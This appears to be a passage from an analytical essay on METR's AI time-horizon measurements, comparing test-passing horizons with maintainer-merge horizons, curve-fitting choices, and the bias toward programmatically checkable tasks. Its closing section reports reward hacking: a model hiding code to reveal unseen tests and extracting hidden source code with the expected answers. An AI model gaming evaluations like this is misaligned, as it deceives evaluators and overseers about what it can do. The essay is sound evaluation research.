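The size of the reduction depends heavily on how steep real success curves are. With q = 0.6, it is fivefold if b is 1 and about 15-fold if b is 0.6. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a b of 0.86. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a b of 0.6.

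If both values are right, then q = 0.6 shortens the horizon about 6.5-fold for the 2025 models and 15-fold for Opus 4.6. Merge horizons would then grow more slowly than test horizons, even if maintainers were no stricter about newer models' code.

The fitting method may partly explain Opus 4.6's flat curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Alexander Barry showed this effect for METR in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

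The change raises b from 0.6 to about 0.9. With q = 0.6, Opus 4.6's merge horizon would rise from about 50 minutes to about 90, and its test horizon would fall by a quarter.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. These horizons imply b = 0.77 and an eightfold reduction at q = 0.6. Barry is very unsure about the size of this correction, because it requires extrapolating from data with extra noise to data with none.

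Barry also fitted curves that share a single slope across all models, and these predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one. Barry's results with the shared slope imply a b of about 0.84. At q = 0.6, the horizon then shrinks 6.8-fold, very close to what METR found for Sonnet 4.5. A 15-fold reduction at that merge rate is probably too pessimistic.

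The formula still relies on a part of the curve that METR measures poorly. At q = 0.6, the merge horizon is the task length at which the agent passes the tests 83% of the time, close to METR's 80% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

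Even so, the choice of scorer matters more than most of the statistical choices. A sevenfold reduction is larger than the effect of changing either the curve or the tasks. The reasonable alternative curves that Barry tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and the choice of tasks often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction.

### From a shorter horizon to a delay

If q and b are the same for every model, (2q − 1)^(1/b) is constant, so merge horizons double as fast as test horizons but reach any given length later. The delay, in doublings, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the test horizon to the merge horizon.

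| Test horizon ÷ merge horizon | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 7 | 2.8 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 15 | 3.9 | 14 months | 27 months |

A fixed discount delays a forecast less when horizons grow faster. A sevenfold discount adds more than a year and a half at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, but less than a year at METR's most recent pace.

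METR's trend lines offer some evidence that b has been stable. In the original data, 80% horizons doubled about as fast as 50% horizons. If the curves had been steadily flattening, the 80% horizons would have grown more slowly. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But these are all test horizons, so they can't show whether q stays the same, and q may well fall as tasks get longer.

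The five pairs of horizons in the March study are not enough to settle this either. METR estimates that merge horizons take 9.8 months longer to double than test horizons, but the 95% interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer. METR finds an interval this wide "hard to take seriously". The data are compatible with both horizons growing at the same rate and with merge horizons hardly growing.

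### How reliable are the 50 and 8 minutes?

Annotators sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into four bands by how long they would take a human: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. METR replaced each band with its geometric mean, so every task in the second band counts as 30 minutes and every task in the third as two hours. Each curve therefore uses at most four task lengths.

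The lowest band is a particular problem because its geometric mean depends on where the band starts. Starting at 1 minute gives a mean of about 4 minutes, and starting at 5 minutes gives about 9. The merge horizons of 2 to 8 minutes are therefore close to or below the shortest tasks in the data, and METR warns that estimating them requires extrapolation. The annotators also probably underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would shorten the merge horizons more than the test horizons and so exaggerate the ratio between them.

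Extrapolation is risky here because a falling logistic curve always approaches 100% for short enough tasks, so it crosses 50% somewhere even if maintainers would never accept half of an agent's patches. Across the five models, maintainers accepted 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If that share were the same at every task length, the formula would give no merge horizon. Either maintainers are more willing to accept very small fixes, or some of the merge horizons in METR's table exist only because METR chose a logistic curve.

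Reviewer strictness also affects the result. METR adjusts its headline merge rates by the 68% golden baseline. For the horizon analysis, it fits curves to the merge decisions and mentions no such adjustment, so the merge horizons are probably based on a standard that the human patches often failed to meet.

A rough adjustment is to count 68% as a perfect score. Half of that is a 34% merge rate, so the adjusted merge horizon is the task length at which the merge curve crosses 34% instead of 50%. On a curve with b = 0.8, that length is 2.3 times as long. Sonnet 4.5's merge horizon rises from 8 minutes to about 18, and the sevenfold gap shrinks to a little under threefold. The delay shrinks to about 5 months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 10 months if they double every seven.

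Starting from the average merge rate gives a larger reduction. After adjustment, maintainers accepted 58% of test-passing patches, which with b = 0.84 in the formula gives a ninefold reduction. The results differ partly because one calculation covers only Sonnet 4.5 and the other averages five models. They also differ on very short tasks, where the fitted curve implies that maintainers accept nearly everything, while a constant q implies that they still reject 42% of passing patches.

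The ninefold figure is also very sensitive to q, because 0.58 is so close to 0.5. If the true golden baseline were 55%, the low end of its plausible range, q would be 0.72 and the horizon would shrink 2.7-fold. If it were 81%, the high end, q would be 0.49 and there would be no merge horizon. The March data are good evidence that a stricter standard shortens these horizons several-fold, but they are too imprecise to tell a threefold reduction from a ninefold one.

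### What does a fall from 50 to 8 minutes mean?

On METR's own suite, a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for an AI than an 8-minute task. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the AIs that attempted it, and found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the shared-slope method on all 12 measures, mainly because it described models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes more accurately.

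Nguyen and Fithian illustrate the point by comparing an AI that has a 4-minute horizon with one that has a 15-minute horizon. The second is almost two doublings ahead on the usual logarithmic chart, but the two AIs' chances of success are much closer than such a gap would normally imply, whether the task takes a person 15 seconds or 16 hours.

Most of the fall from 50 to 8 minutes lies within this flat stretch. If the same pattern holds for SWE-bench tasks, the fall from 50 to 30 minutes reflects a real difference in difficulty, and the further fall to 8 adds little to it. The exact merge horizon would also be unstable, because a slight change in the reviewers' strictness could move it from 8 minutes to 20.

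The flat stretch also affects the delay. A sevenfold fall in the time horizon normally corresponds to 2.8 doublings. If the part of the fall below 30 minutes added no delay, only 0.7 doublings would remain, or about 3 months at the recent pace and 5 months at the long-run pace. These figures are lower limits because the curve is not completely flat.

Calculating the delay from q avoids this problem. With q = 0.6, an agent must raise its odds of passing the tests fivefold before half of its patches are mergeable. How long that takes depends on how fast models improve, not on how human minutes relate to difficulty. At b = 0.84, the fivefold increase takes about 2.8 doublings of the test horizon, or 10 months at the recent pace. The main uncertainty is then the value of q.

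Newer models have moved beyond the flat stretch. For a model with a 16-hour test horizon, a sevenfold reduction gives a merge horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. Difficulty rises fairly steadily between those two lengths, so the reduction would exclude tasks that really are easier for the agent than those at its test horizon. METR's 1.1 suite has no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that length. If the curve flattened again or became steeper, the same merge rate would shorten the horizon by a different factor.

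## Do time-horizon suites favour work that a program can check?

METR built its time-horizon suite from tasks that a program can score, so the suite favours that kind of work. A stricter reviewer can correct lenient scores on these tasks, but cannot add the tasks that the suite leaves out. Agents appear to be weaker on much of that missing work, such as designing a good experiment or judging an argument. Even if METR scored every run perfectly, its time horizons would therefore probably be too long for software and research work as a whole. It is harder to tell whether they also grow too fast.

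### Lenient scores and missing tasks

Suppose a program can check the results of half of a company's two-hour jobs. An agent completes 80% of those jobs and 20% of the jobs a program can't check, and every success is good enough to keep. On a representative sample of the two-hour jobs, the agent succeeds half the time, so its 50% horizon is two hours.

A benchmark of only the checkable jobs would show 80% success at two hours. If b, the steepness of the success curve, is 0.8, the horizon is more than 11 hours. A maintainer who reviewed all the agent's work on the benchmark would find nothing wrong with it, because the error in the horizon comes entirely from the jobs the benchmark omits.

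Both errors can affect the same horizon. The sevenfold reduction that METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrects only for lenient scoring, because every task in SWE-bench Verified comes with tests. Adding tasks without tests could shorten the horizon further.

### What METR admits to its suite

The 97 HCAST tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They belong to 46 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task less weight if its family is larger. In a nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. Harder tasks include fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

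Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. The instructions usually run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. An agent can solve every task by editing text and running commands, and most tasks involve no images.

RE-Bench's seven research problems are more open-ended, since an agent can try many approaches, but a program still gives each result a numerical score. The 66 shortest tasks are multiple-choice or completion questions. One example is choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

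METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. For the 2025 paper, it also made sure that at least one person had completed each task from the instructions provided. These rules make the comparison between people and agents fairer and keep the cost down. METR needs hundreds of runs for each model, and a program can score them quickly, while human reviewers would have to do a great deal of work.

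The same rules exclude much of what software engineers do, such as finding out what a customer wants, agreeing on a design with another team, or deciding which of twenty bugs to fix first. The suite has no tasks in which the agent exchanges messages with a person, so very long horizons are hard to interpret, as one of the measure's developers explained in a note for METR. A three-year horizon could mean either that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone.

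According to the note, selection bias is also possible. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. If they expect AI to get better at debugging sooner than at negotiating, they will write more debugging tasks, and measured horizons will grow faster than horizons on a random sample of work.

### Why outsiders' times are too long

METR's human times come from people who are new to the code, and METR says these times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. A package's maintainer may recognize a bug from a similar one last year, know which file to open, and know whether the project would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work this out or guess, which helps explain why contractors were so much slower than maintainers on METR's own pull requests.

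This affects the horizon even if the agent's work is flawless. An agent that can only just do a job that takes a contractor two hours gets credit for two hours, although it would save a maintainer far less time.

The size of the error may depend on the length of the task. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours to learn their way around a project. A job that takes an insider one hour then takes the newcomer four hours, which is four times as long, but a 40-hour job takes 43 hours, which is only about 8% longer. In this case, horizons based on insiders' times would start lower than METR's but grow faster.

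But some knowledge takes much longer than three hours to acquire. A newcomer may take months to learn why the team abandoned an earlier design or which customers depend on an odd feature. If longer projects require more of such knowledge, the overstatement could persist or grow. METR's comparison covered too few of its own pull requests to settle the question.

### What did METR find about messy tasks?

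In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much it matters that their tasks are tidier than real work. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that make real work harder, and gave it one point for each feature it had. These features include a limited resource that the agent can use up, a novel situation, an environment that changes while the agent works, and the lack of any provided way to check the answer.

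Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The table converts this effect into time horizons for a model with a two-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness. It assumes that b is 0.8 and that the effect is the same at every task length.

| Extra messiness points | Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
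|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 1 | 42% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 2 | 34% | 52 minutes |
| 3 | 26% | 32 minutes |

Three extra points shorten the horizon almost fourfold. Real projects could easily have more than three extra points, because METR's tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the table that far would be guesswork, since none of their tasks scored above 8.

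They also compared how fast agents improved on the tidier and messier halves of the tasks. Success rates were lower on the messier half but rose at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. This is the best direct evidence that a benchmark of tidy tasks can show the rate of improvement accurately while overstating how often agents succeed on messier work.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because a program scored the tasks in both halves, and even the messier half was tidy by the standards of real work. If progress is slower only on work that no program can score, this comparison wouldn't show it. Kwa and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

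Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the paper's main finding should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. This is a fair complaint about how people read the chart, since few who share it know about the messiness results. But the 30% figure covers models from early 2025 or before, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with a horizon of around 50 minutes, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. A low success rate at one date also doesn't show how fast the rate is rising.

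### Horizons in other domains

METR later applied the same method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software. For visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly (METR). At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every seven months, visual computer use would be three to four years behind software.

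METR found similar exponential growth in the other domains, although horizon lengths differed widely. This supports the idea that the choice of tasks mainly affects the length of the horizon rather than its growth rate. But mathematics problems and computer-use benchmarks also have results that a program can check, so the comparison may understate how much horizons vary across work in general.

Human time also predicts difficulty better on some sets of tasks than on others. SWE-Lancer is OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, and a job's price should roughly reflect how many hours it takes an engineer. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The METR note reports this as an unexplained exception. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, the logistic curve used to calculate the time horizon has little meaning for those jobs.

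### Training on work that a program can check

Developers now train models on the kind of task that METR measures. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the approaches that earned high scores more likely. When a program does the scoring, developers can grade huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to read them. A new research direction may take months to show results, and experts may still disagree about its value, so developers get few scores to train on, and those scores are less reliable.

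The bias in METR's suite is difficult to remove because, as METR notes, anything a program can grade can also become a training exercise. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, and those companies have far more money to spend on such tasks.

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models are less likely to train on them and memorize the answers, but a developer can still buy or write thousands of similar exercises. A model that practises on these may get better at METR's tasks without getting much better at the work they are meant to represent.

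Epoch AI found signs of this pattern when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and where developers have deliberately focused. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of detecting a change.

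The WeirdML result suggests that checkability isn't the whole explanation. A program can score those problems too, so if the lack of acceleration is real, what developers choose to train on also matters. Skills may also carry over from checkable to uncheckable work. A model that learns to notice and correct its mistakes while debugging may do the same when it plans an experiment. Training on checkable rewards is a reason to expect uneven progress, but it doesn't establish how uneven that progress will be.

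### Where a few tasks can move the result

Targeted training has a larger effect when the suite has few tasks near a model's horizon. Suppose a suite has 15 tasks that take people around two hours, and four of them are cybersecurity puzzles. A model solves each of the 15 half the time, and then its developer trains it on similar puzzles until it always solves those four. Its success rate across the 15 rises from 50% to 63%. If these tasks alone determined the model's horizon, the horizon would almost double (with b = 0.8), although the model had improved at only one kind of work.

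If a suite had 150 varied tasks around two hours long, and still only four such puzzles, the horizon would rise by about 7%. In practice, shorter and longer tasks also help determine the curve, so a thin suite would distort the horizon by less than a doubling. The distortion could still be large enough to change which of two rival models ranks higher.

By January 2026, METR's suite had too few tasks longer than two hours, and most of the longer ones had no human timings (METR). Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that if METR had consistently misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could also be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly noted that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to show whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

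Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. Somebody has to invent each task, make sure a program can score it, and pay experts to work on it for days. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human timings had already taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete.

### The judgment tasks of November 2026

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues addressed both the shortage of long tasks and the lack of judgment in the earlier suite. The update includes open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. Faisal says the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Having more long tasks makes the update less vulnerable to a handful of odd results, but more dependent on whether METR estimated the task lengths correctly.

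If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by more than that of shorter ones, time horizons will appear to grow faster than they really do, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty for AI against human time, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

In one of the judgment tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, the kind of test METR creates and runs, and its researchers scored the designs. A program can't easily grade this skilled work, because a design can look complete and still measure the wrong thing. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

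METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The newer rating seems inconsistent with the lack of any useful design. A borderline rating may mean that a design has some merit but isn't good enough for METR to adopt.

The evaluation-design task tests inside knowledge as well as judgment. METR's researchers know which risks worry them most, which tests they have already tried and which they have the resources to run. An experienced researcher from outside METR might also struggle to produce something they would use. Without scores for outsiders on the same task, it is hard to tell poor judgment from a lack of inside knowledge.

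In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is more informative than the evaluation-design result because it includes a human comparison. But grading philosophy is very different from software engineering, and a model that grades arguments poorly could still be good at deciding how to fix a bug.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He also said a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR has only a few judgment tasks, enough to show that a weakness exists but too few to measure it precisely.

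Agents do much better on long and expensive tasks when there is a clear measure of progress. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described agents at AI companies completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security holes or making code faster. Progress on such projects is easy to check. Agents were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an opponent's actions.

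METR (2026) saw the same strength when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, judging the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In a NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, so a clock can measure success. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

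In a similar test, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of general capabilities. As with METR's evaluation designs, the models may have fallen short partly because they lacked knowledge that only insiders have. Still, the result is evidence from a second organization that high benchmark scores don't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

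### Can tidy tasks still show the trend?

METR's main defence is that a tidy suite can still give the right doubling time, in which case forecasts based on it are only somewhat early. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argues that even if its measured time horizons are off by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold overestimate would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at a seven-month doubling time and one year at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months.

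Several results support this defence. Progress was similar on the tidier and messier halves of METR's tasks, and other domains showed exponential growth too. ErnestScribbler carried errors in the human times through the calculation and found that they made little difference to the doubling time. But that re-analysis used METR's own tasks, so it can't detect a bias in which tasks METR chose. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

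The defence is weakest for the most recent growth, because METR compared the tidier and messier halves of its tasks using models released up to early 2025, when reinforcement learning on checkable rewards had only begun to affect the leading models. Progress could have been equally fast on both kinds of work until then and diverged afterwards.

A small difference in doubling time would soon matter. Suppose horizons on checkable work now double every 3.6 months, while horizons on other work still double every seven. After two years, the first would have grown about 100-fold and the second about 11-fold, so the ratio between them would be about nine times what it was at the start. A forecaster who assumed a constant ratio would predict much too early a date for agents to handle uncheckable work.

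Work that a program can't check also limits how much a company can automate if agents improve only on checkable tasks. If 60% of its jobs have no automatic check, an agent that did every checkable job perfectly and failed all the others would complete only 40% of the jobs. Uncheckable jobs may also demand greater reliability, because bad results are harder to catch. The METR note suggests that some of these jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. A 50% horizon was not meant to measure reliability at that level.

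The ratings for evaluation design show that models have improved at judgment too. But a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how many hours of human work separate those ratings. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal), and he expects their trends to remain difficult to establish.

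## Does the gap between tests and review grow as tasks get longer?

For any one model, maintainers probably accept a smaller share of test-passing work as tasks get longer. Merge horizons could still grow as fast as test horizons if each new model maintains its quality over proportionally longer tasks. Nobody has measured whether this happens. METR's larger review study covered a narrow range of task lengths, and its smaller one had only four test-passing changes to review.

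### Two views of longer work

In its August 2025 study, METR raised the possibility of a constant discount, in which softer goals such as documentation and style lag behind core functionality but improve at a similar pace.

The case for this view is that many quality faults are habits. An agent that never updates the documentation will fail review on both a 20-line fix and a 2,000-line feature. If its developer trains it to do so, its acceptance rate rises at both lengths. The August results are consistent with this view, since the agent's quality faults were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed.

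Much of the case for a growing gap comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026). It finds that AIs have poor taste and judgment in many domains, and that these improve substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. Poor taste seems to be a major limit on code quality even when the task is very well specified. But the paper also estimates that time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and finds no sign that this gap is growing rapidly.

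There are two reasons to expect weak judgment to matter more on longer tasks. First, a bigger change has to meet more requirements that no test covers. If an agent meets each one 98% of the time, it meets all of them 90% of the time when there are 5, but only 49% of the time when there are 35. Second, early mistakes compound. An agent that picks a poor data format at the start of a 40-hour job will write everything else around it. The tests may all pass, but if a reviewer objects to the format, most of the job has to be redone.

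METR thought it somewhat unlikely that documentation and code quality would matter less once AIs do most of the engineering, because both seem more useful as projects grow.

The arithmetic with 35 requirements is too pessimistic if faults cluster. An agent that misunderstands one convention may break it in 30 places, and a reviewer can ask for all 30 repairs in one comment. Large changes written by people also attract more objections, so some of the fall in acceptance would not be specific to AI.

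### A ceiling on the merge horizon

Let q(t) be the conditional merge rate for tasks that take a person time t. The agent's chance of producing a mergeable result is then q(t) × p(t), where p(t) is its chance of passing the tests. As an illustration, suppose that

q(t) = 0.9 × 2^(−t/8 hours)

Maintainers would then accept 90% of passing work on the very shortest tasks, 45% on eight-hour tasks and 22.5% on 16-hour tasks. An agent that passed every test would have a 50% merge horizon of about 6.8 hours, the task length at which q(t) falls to one half (8 × log₂(1.8)), so better test scores could not raise the horizon any further.

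The table compares this case with a constant q of 0.9, which gives a constant discount. The steepness of the success curve, b, is set to 0.8 in both columns.

| Test horizon | Merge horizon if q is always 0.9 | Merge horizon if q halves every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour 31 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 8 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| 32 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours 34 minutes |
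| 128 hours | 97 hours | 5 hours 51 minutes |
| 512 hours | 387 hours | 6 hours 26 minutes |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at a two-hour test horizon, but they differ by a factor of more than 16 at 128 hours.

Starting at 90% acceptance is generous, since METR's adjusted merge rate was 58% on the small tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If acceptance started at 58% and halved every eight hours, the ceiling would be about 1 hour 40 minutes.

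A better model could raise the ceiling, because nothing fixes the halving length at eight hours. Call it L. With acceptance starting at 90%, the ceiling is about 0.85 × L, so it doubles whenever L doubles. Suppose that the test horizon grows from 8 hours to 128 hours, which is four doublings, and that L starts at 8 hours:

| Growth in L over the same period | Merge horizon at the start | Merge horizon at the end |
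|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 43 minutes | 5 hours 51 minutes |
| Two doublings | 2 hours 43 minutes | 18 hours |
| Four doublings | 2 hours 43 minutes | 43 hours |

In the bottom row, the merge horizon stays at 34% of the test horizon throughout, even though maintainers reject a larger share of every model's work on longer tasks. An acceptance rate that falls with task length for one model is therefore not enough to show that the gap between the horizons is growing. L would also have to grow more slowly than the test horizon.

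Which of these happens depends on why reviewers object. If agents write poor code mainly when a task is near the limit of their ability, the problem will move to longer tasks as models improve, and L will keep pace. If reviewers object because a change is large, or because design judgment improves slowly, L will fall behind.

### Do failures accumulate at a steady rate?

Regular halving follows if an agent runs a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for METR's test results. The hours are human working time, as in the time horizon, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task then has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

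In the model, a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer number to estimate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

The model extends easily to review. Suppose an agent makes mistakes that fail the tests at one constant rate, with half-life T, and mistakes that only a reviewer would catch at another, with half-life L. The two risks add up, so the merge horizon M follows from

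1/M = 1/T + 1/L

If T and L are both 8 hours, M is 4 hours. If only T improves tenfold, M rises to 7.3 hours, and further gains in T can never bring it to 8. If both improve tenfold, M also improves tenfold, to 40 hours. Constant hazard therefore predicts that acceptance falls as tasks get longer, but it is compatible with either view of how the horizons grow.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a lower k means the risk falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the predicted success rate is 6% with constant risk, 20% with a k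 of 0.6, and 31% with a k of 0.37.

If the mistakes that reviewers catch followed the same pattern, there would still be a ceiling. It would be 6.1 hours instead of 6.8 if k were 0.6 and acceptance still fell from 90% to 45% over eight hours.

The risk of failure may also appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, a much gentler drop than a single constant rate would give, even though its risk stays constant within each task. By four hours the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, so the average success rate beyond that point depends mostly on the easy ones.

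*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't rule this out. Whenever b is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant risks or a mixture of tasks with rising risks could produce exactly the same curve. The same problem would affect a chart of acceptance against task length. If some projects are lenient and others strict, acceptance could level off on long tasks simply because the lenient projects supply most of the accepted changes.

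Zhao also tested whether a model does the same steps worse when they belong to a longer task. The model had to work through a chain of arithmetic steps, each time multiplying the previous answer by one listed number and adding another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them right in 573. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

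Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate answer, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. Length therefore caused more errors than the extra steps alone would have, but restarting from a correct answer removed the excess. Both models are small and arithmetic is very different from software engineering, so the size of the effect is only weak evidence about current coding agents.

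*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell by a constant proportion per unit of length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly at a critical length, with strong models staying nearly perfect until then. If reviewers' acceptance also dropped suddenly, a study of short tasks would find no decline.

### Small patches and large ones

METR's two review studies seem to support a growing gap. Reviewers rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches in the March 2026 study, where the human fixes averaged about 17 lines, and all of them in the August 2025 study, where the human changes averaged more than 500. METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable, and several other differences between the studies could explain the contrast even if size had no effect.

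The August agent ran on a single model from early 2025, while most of the March models were newer. In March, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but all four passing changes in August were missing tests. The August reviewers judged no human changes, so nobody knows how many 500-line human changes they would have accepted. Four passing changes are also too few to rule out chance.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of task length. The August changes were perhaps 30 times larger than those in March, but the tasks did not take 30 times as long. Developers averaged 1.3 hours on the August issues, which is within the range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified. The human version of the slice-grapheme-clusters function is only about 40 lines long, and METR notes that the pull request needed significant additional code around it.

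A better test would compare short and long tasks within the March study, where the reviewers and instructions were the same. But its tasks vary little in length, so it could miss a real decline in acceptance as tasks get longer. If acceptance halved with every eight hours of task length, as in the illustrative curve, it would fall only from 86% on 30-minute tasks to 76% on two-hour tasks. METR would need about 220 passing patches at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the study had 265 in total, from five models.

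### Cheating on the longest tasks

Reward hacking can also make test scores less trustworthy as tasks get longer. A run that passes by cheating is an extreme case of work that passes the tests but that no maintainer would merge.

Suppose an agent cheats successfully on 5% of the tasks it can't do honestly, whatever their length. On short tasks, where it succeeds honestly 90% of the time, fewer than one in 100 of its passes are fake. On long tasks, where it succeeds honestly 20% of the time, one pass in six is fake. The share of fake passes is higher on long tasks because the agent succeeds honestly less often, even though it is no more inclined to cheat.

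METR ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

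| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top and bottom rows differ by more than four doublings, and METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating left no data on several informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

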